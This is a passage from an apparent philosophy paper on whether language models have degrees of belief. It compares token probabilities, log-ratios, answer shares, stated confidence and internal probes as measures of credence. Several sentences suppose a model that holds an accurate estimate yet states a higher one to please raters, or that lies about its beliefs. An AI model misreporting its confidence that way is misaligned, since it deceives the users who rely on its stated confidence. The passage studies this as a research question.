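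The prompts supplied the payoffs, so the experiment shows that a model can combine an estimate with assigned values. It does not show what the model itself values, if anything. Smolin and Wilder also did not compare models before and after reinforcement learning, so the coherence of the strongest models could come from any part of their training.

### Token probability as a credence

Hofweber and colleagues make the best case for token probabilities. They ask the model whether a proposition $p$ is the case, add up the probabilities of all replies that agree, $as(p)$, and of all that disagree, $ds(p)$, and define the credence as

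$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p)+ds(p)}$$

If the model agrees with probability 0.45, disagrees with probability 0.15 and otherwise evades the question, its credence is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. This definition of credence covers any proposition and uses only the model's own probabilities.

Keeling and Street considered nearly the same ratio and rejected it. Replies such as "probably" and "unsure" also express attitudes to the proposition, and there is no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". Different wordings of the same question also give different ratios. Hofweber and colleagues leave out hedged replies because they want to compare a model's hedges with its credence. One odd result is that a model that replies "probably not" 90% of the time, "yes" 9% and "no" 1% gets a credence of 0.9, because only the "yes" and "no" replies count.

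Reward training raises a more serious objection. Hofweber and colleagues argue that if a model aims at truth, its credences should have a low Brier score, and that credences which break the laws of probability always score worse than some set that obeys them. Suppose that $p$ is true in 60% of the cases that a model can't tell apart. A reward for correct answers favours always saying "yes", which makes the ratio 1 and the expected squared error 0.40, whereas a ratio of 0.6 would have an error of 0.24. So the training that is supposed to make the model aim at truth moves the ratio away from the accurate value. Checking for coherence would not reveal the error, because a credence of 1 in $p$ and 0 in its negation also obeys the laws of probability.

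The token probability also does badly on the third test. A credence is supposed to combine with values to produce a choice, but a policy's token probability is already its tendency to choose. When training is unfinished, the token probability can still help rank answers, much as a person's hesitation is some evidence of their credence without being a credence itself.

### The log-ratio as a credence

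The log-ratio between the trained model and its reference model does better on the first two tests. Under the conditions described earlier, it recovers differences in the chance of being right, and in the table it rises from 0.6 to 0.9 when the clue is added.

This method fails when values change because it recovers expected reward. Doubling the reward for B lowers the recovered chance of A from 0.6 to 0.4, even though the question is the same. An analyst who knows the new reward can correct for this, but after RLHF nobody knows it.

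The log-ratio also isn't available to the model whose credence it is meant to be. An analyst computes it from the trained and reference networks, and the trained network doesn't contain a separate copy of the reference network. The trained logits equal the reference logits plus the log-ratio, up to a constant, so the log-ratio does affect what the model writes, but only in the choice from which the analyst computed it. A credence in A should also affect whether the model bets on A, advises someone to rely on A or checks A again, and the log-ratio for the answer doesn't guarantee any of these effects.

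### Answer share as a credence

The answer share comes closer than a token probability to measuring an attitude toward a proposition, because it doesn't depend on one wording or one chain of reasoning. It also rises with accuracy in many of the models described earlier.

Keeling and Street are less critical of an answer's share of samples than of its token probability, provided that the sampling settings don't distort the share. However, they find no explanation of why the share should reflect a credence. Nakkiran and colleagues have since partly explained this for base models that answer directly, but their explanation depends on log loss and doesn't extend to training that rewards correct answers.

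The best objection is that the answer share may not be the credence of any single run. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a case's probabilities came from differences in the reasoning. Probabilities given after one piece of reasoning usually predicted decisions made after that same reasoning better than decisions made after another. Different runs of one model can therefore act on different estimates, and the answer share adds up their conclusions. Similarly, if nine of twelve jurors vote to convict, the jury's 75% vote share need not match any juror's confidence, since every juror may be certain.

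A user normally receives one response, which follows from its own reasoning. This counts against treating the believer as the model as a whole rather than a single run. The share of responses that give a particular answer would guide choice only if software sampled many responses and acted on the result, and then the degree of belief would belong to that larger system.

### Stated confidence as a credence

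Stated confidence trained with a scoring rule has the strongest claim of the four, because the training separates belief from value. Suppose a correct answer is worth $v$ and the developer subtracts a Brier penalty, as in RLCR. For an answer with a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward of stating $q$ is

$$v\,p - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2$$

The value $v$ affects which answer is best but not which confidence is best. For the two earlier options, the model should state a confidence of 0.6 in the one worth 1 and 0.3 in the one worth 2. Their total expected rewards are 0.36 and 0.39, so the model should choose the second option while stating that this option will probably fail. Only this candidate lets an observer see the choice and the belief separately.

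Keeling and Street object to stated confidence in general because the model draws it at random, so the number in any one response is partly luck. They suggest looking at where repeated statements cluster, which would answer the objection for a model whose statements vary little. The order of the options in a prompt shouldn't affect a credence, but it can affect a model's output, another weakness that Wagner and Abend mention even though they favour stated probabilities.

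A philosophical objection is that "60%" expresses a belief about a probability, which is not obviously the same as believing something to degree 0.6. Someone may know that a sealed laboratory report either strongly supports or strongly undermines a claim, without knowing which. That person could have a middling credence in the claim without thinking that its probability given the report's contents is near 50%. Lennertz defends the view that credences are thoughts about probability against cases like this in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?* The dispute matters little for the tests. If the two possibilities are equally likely and the report is equally strong either way, a scoring rule favours stating 50% whichever view is right.

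The strongest objection is that the reward scores the stated probability but not whether the model acts on it. A model could write "60%" and then refuse a bet at even odds on the same answer without losing any reward in training. Accuracy on familiar questions doesn't rule this out, and the RLCR models were often inaccurate on unfamiliar ones. Smolin and Wilder offer some reassurance, since they found that in the best models one stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses combined. But they tested general-purpose models that aren't known to have had scoring-rule training. Giving an RLCR model the same 13 decisions would show whether its stated confidence guides its choices.

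### A credence that no output reports

A model might also contain a credence that none of these four numbers reflects. After reinforcement learning, a network could estimate that A has a 0.6 chance of being right, use that estimate to choose A, and then write A with probability 1. A model trained to please raters could have an accurate estimate and state a higher one. Hofweber and colleagues accept that their definition covers only "revealed belief" and fails for a model that lies.

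For this reason, Herrmann and Levinstein recommend looking inside the network. They set four requirements for an internal state to count as belief-like. The state should be accurate on questions whose answers the model should have learned, coherent across negations and rewordings, and similar across subjects, and the model should use it to produce its output. A common way to look for such a state is to train a probe, a small separate model that takes the network's hidden state as input and predicts whether a statement is true.

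A successful probe does not establish that a model has degrees of belief. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) built probes that were highly accurate on their own dataset, which contained no negated statements. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements about common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Keeling and Street add that a state can carry information about truth without being a belief, since a desire that happened to correlate with truth would carry the same information. A state that separates true from false also need not come in degrees. The same reasons for caution apply to the RLVR model described earlier, whose hidden state predicted correctness better than its answer token did.

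To show that a model uses an internal state, researchers must change that state and observe the effect. Marks and Tegmark (2023) altered hidden states that seemed to represent truth and checked whether a model then judged statements differently. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a broader test, in which researchers weaken a model's belief that umbrellas keep people dry, and the model then recommends a newspaper for a walk in the rain. Such tests are hard because the right effect depends on the model's aims. Accurate beliefs help both a truthful model and a deceptive one, but the two write different things.

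For a model trained by reward, an experiment would have to distinguish a degree of belief from expected reward. Researchers could train a model on invented options, varying each option's chance of success independently of the size of its reward. They would look for an internal state that tracks the chance of success, does not vary with the size of the reward, and responds to new evidence in the prompt. Then they would shift that state from 0.3 to 0.6 for one option without changing the prompt. If the state is a degree of belief, the model should now prefer an option worth 2 to a sure reward of 1, because the option's expected reward has risen from 0.6 to 1.2. It should also accept an even-odds bet on the option succeeding that it refused before, and its stated confidence should rise if it reports honestly. If only the stated confidence changed, the researchers would have found part of the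 process that produces confidence statements rather than a belief.
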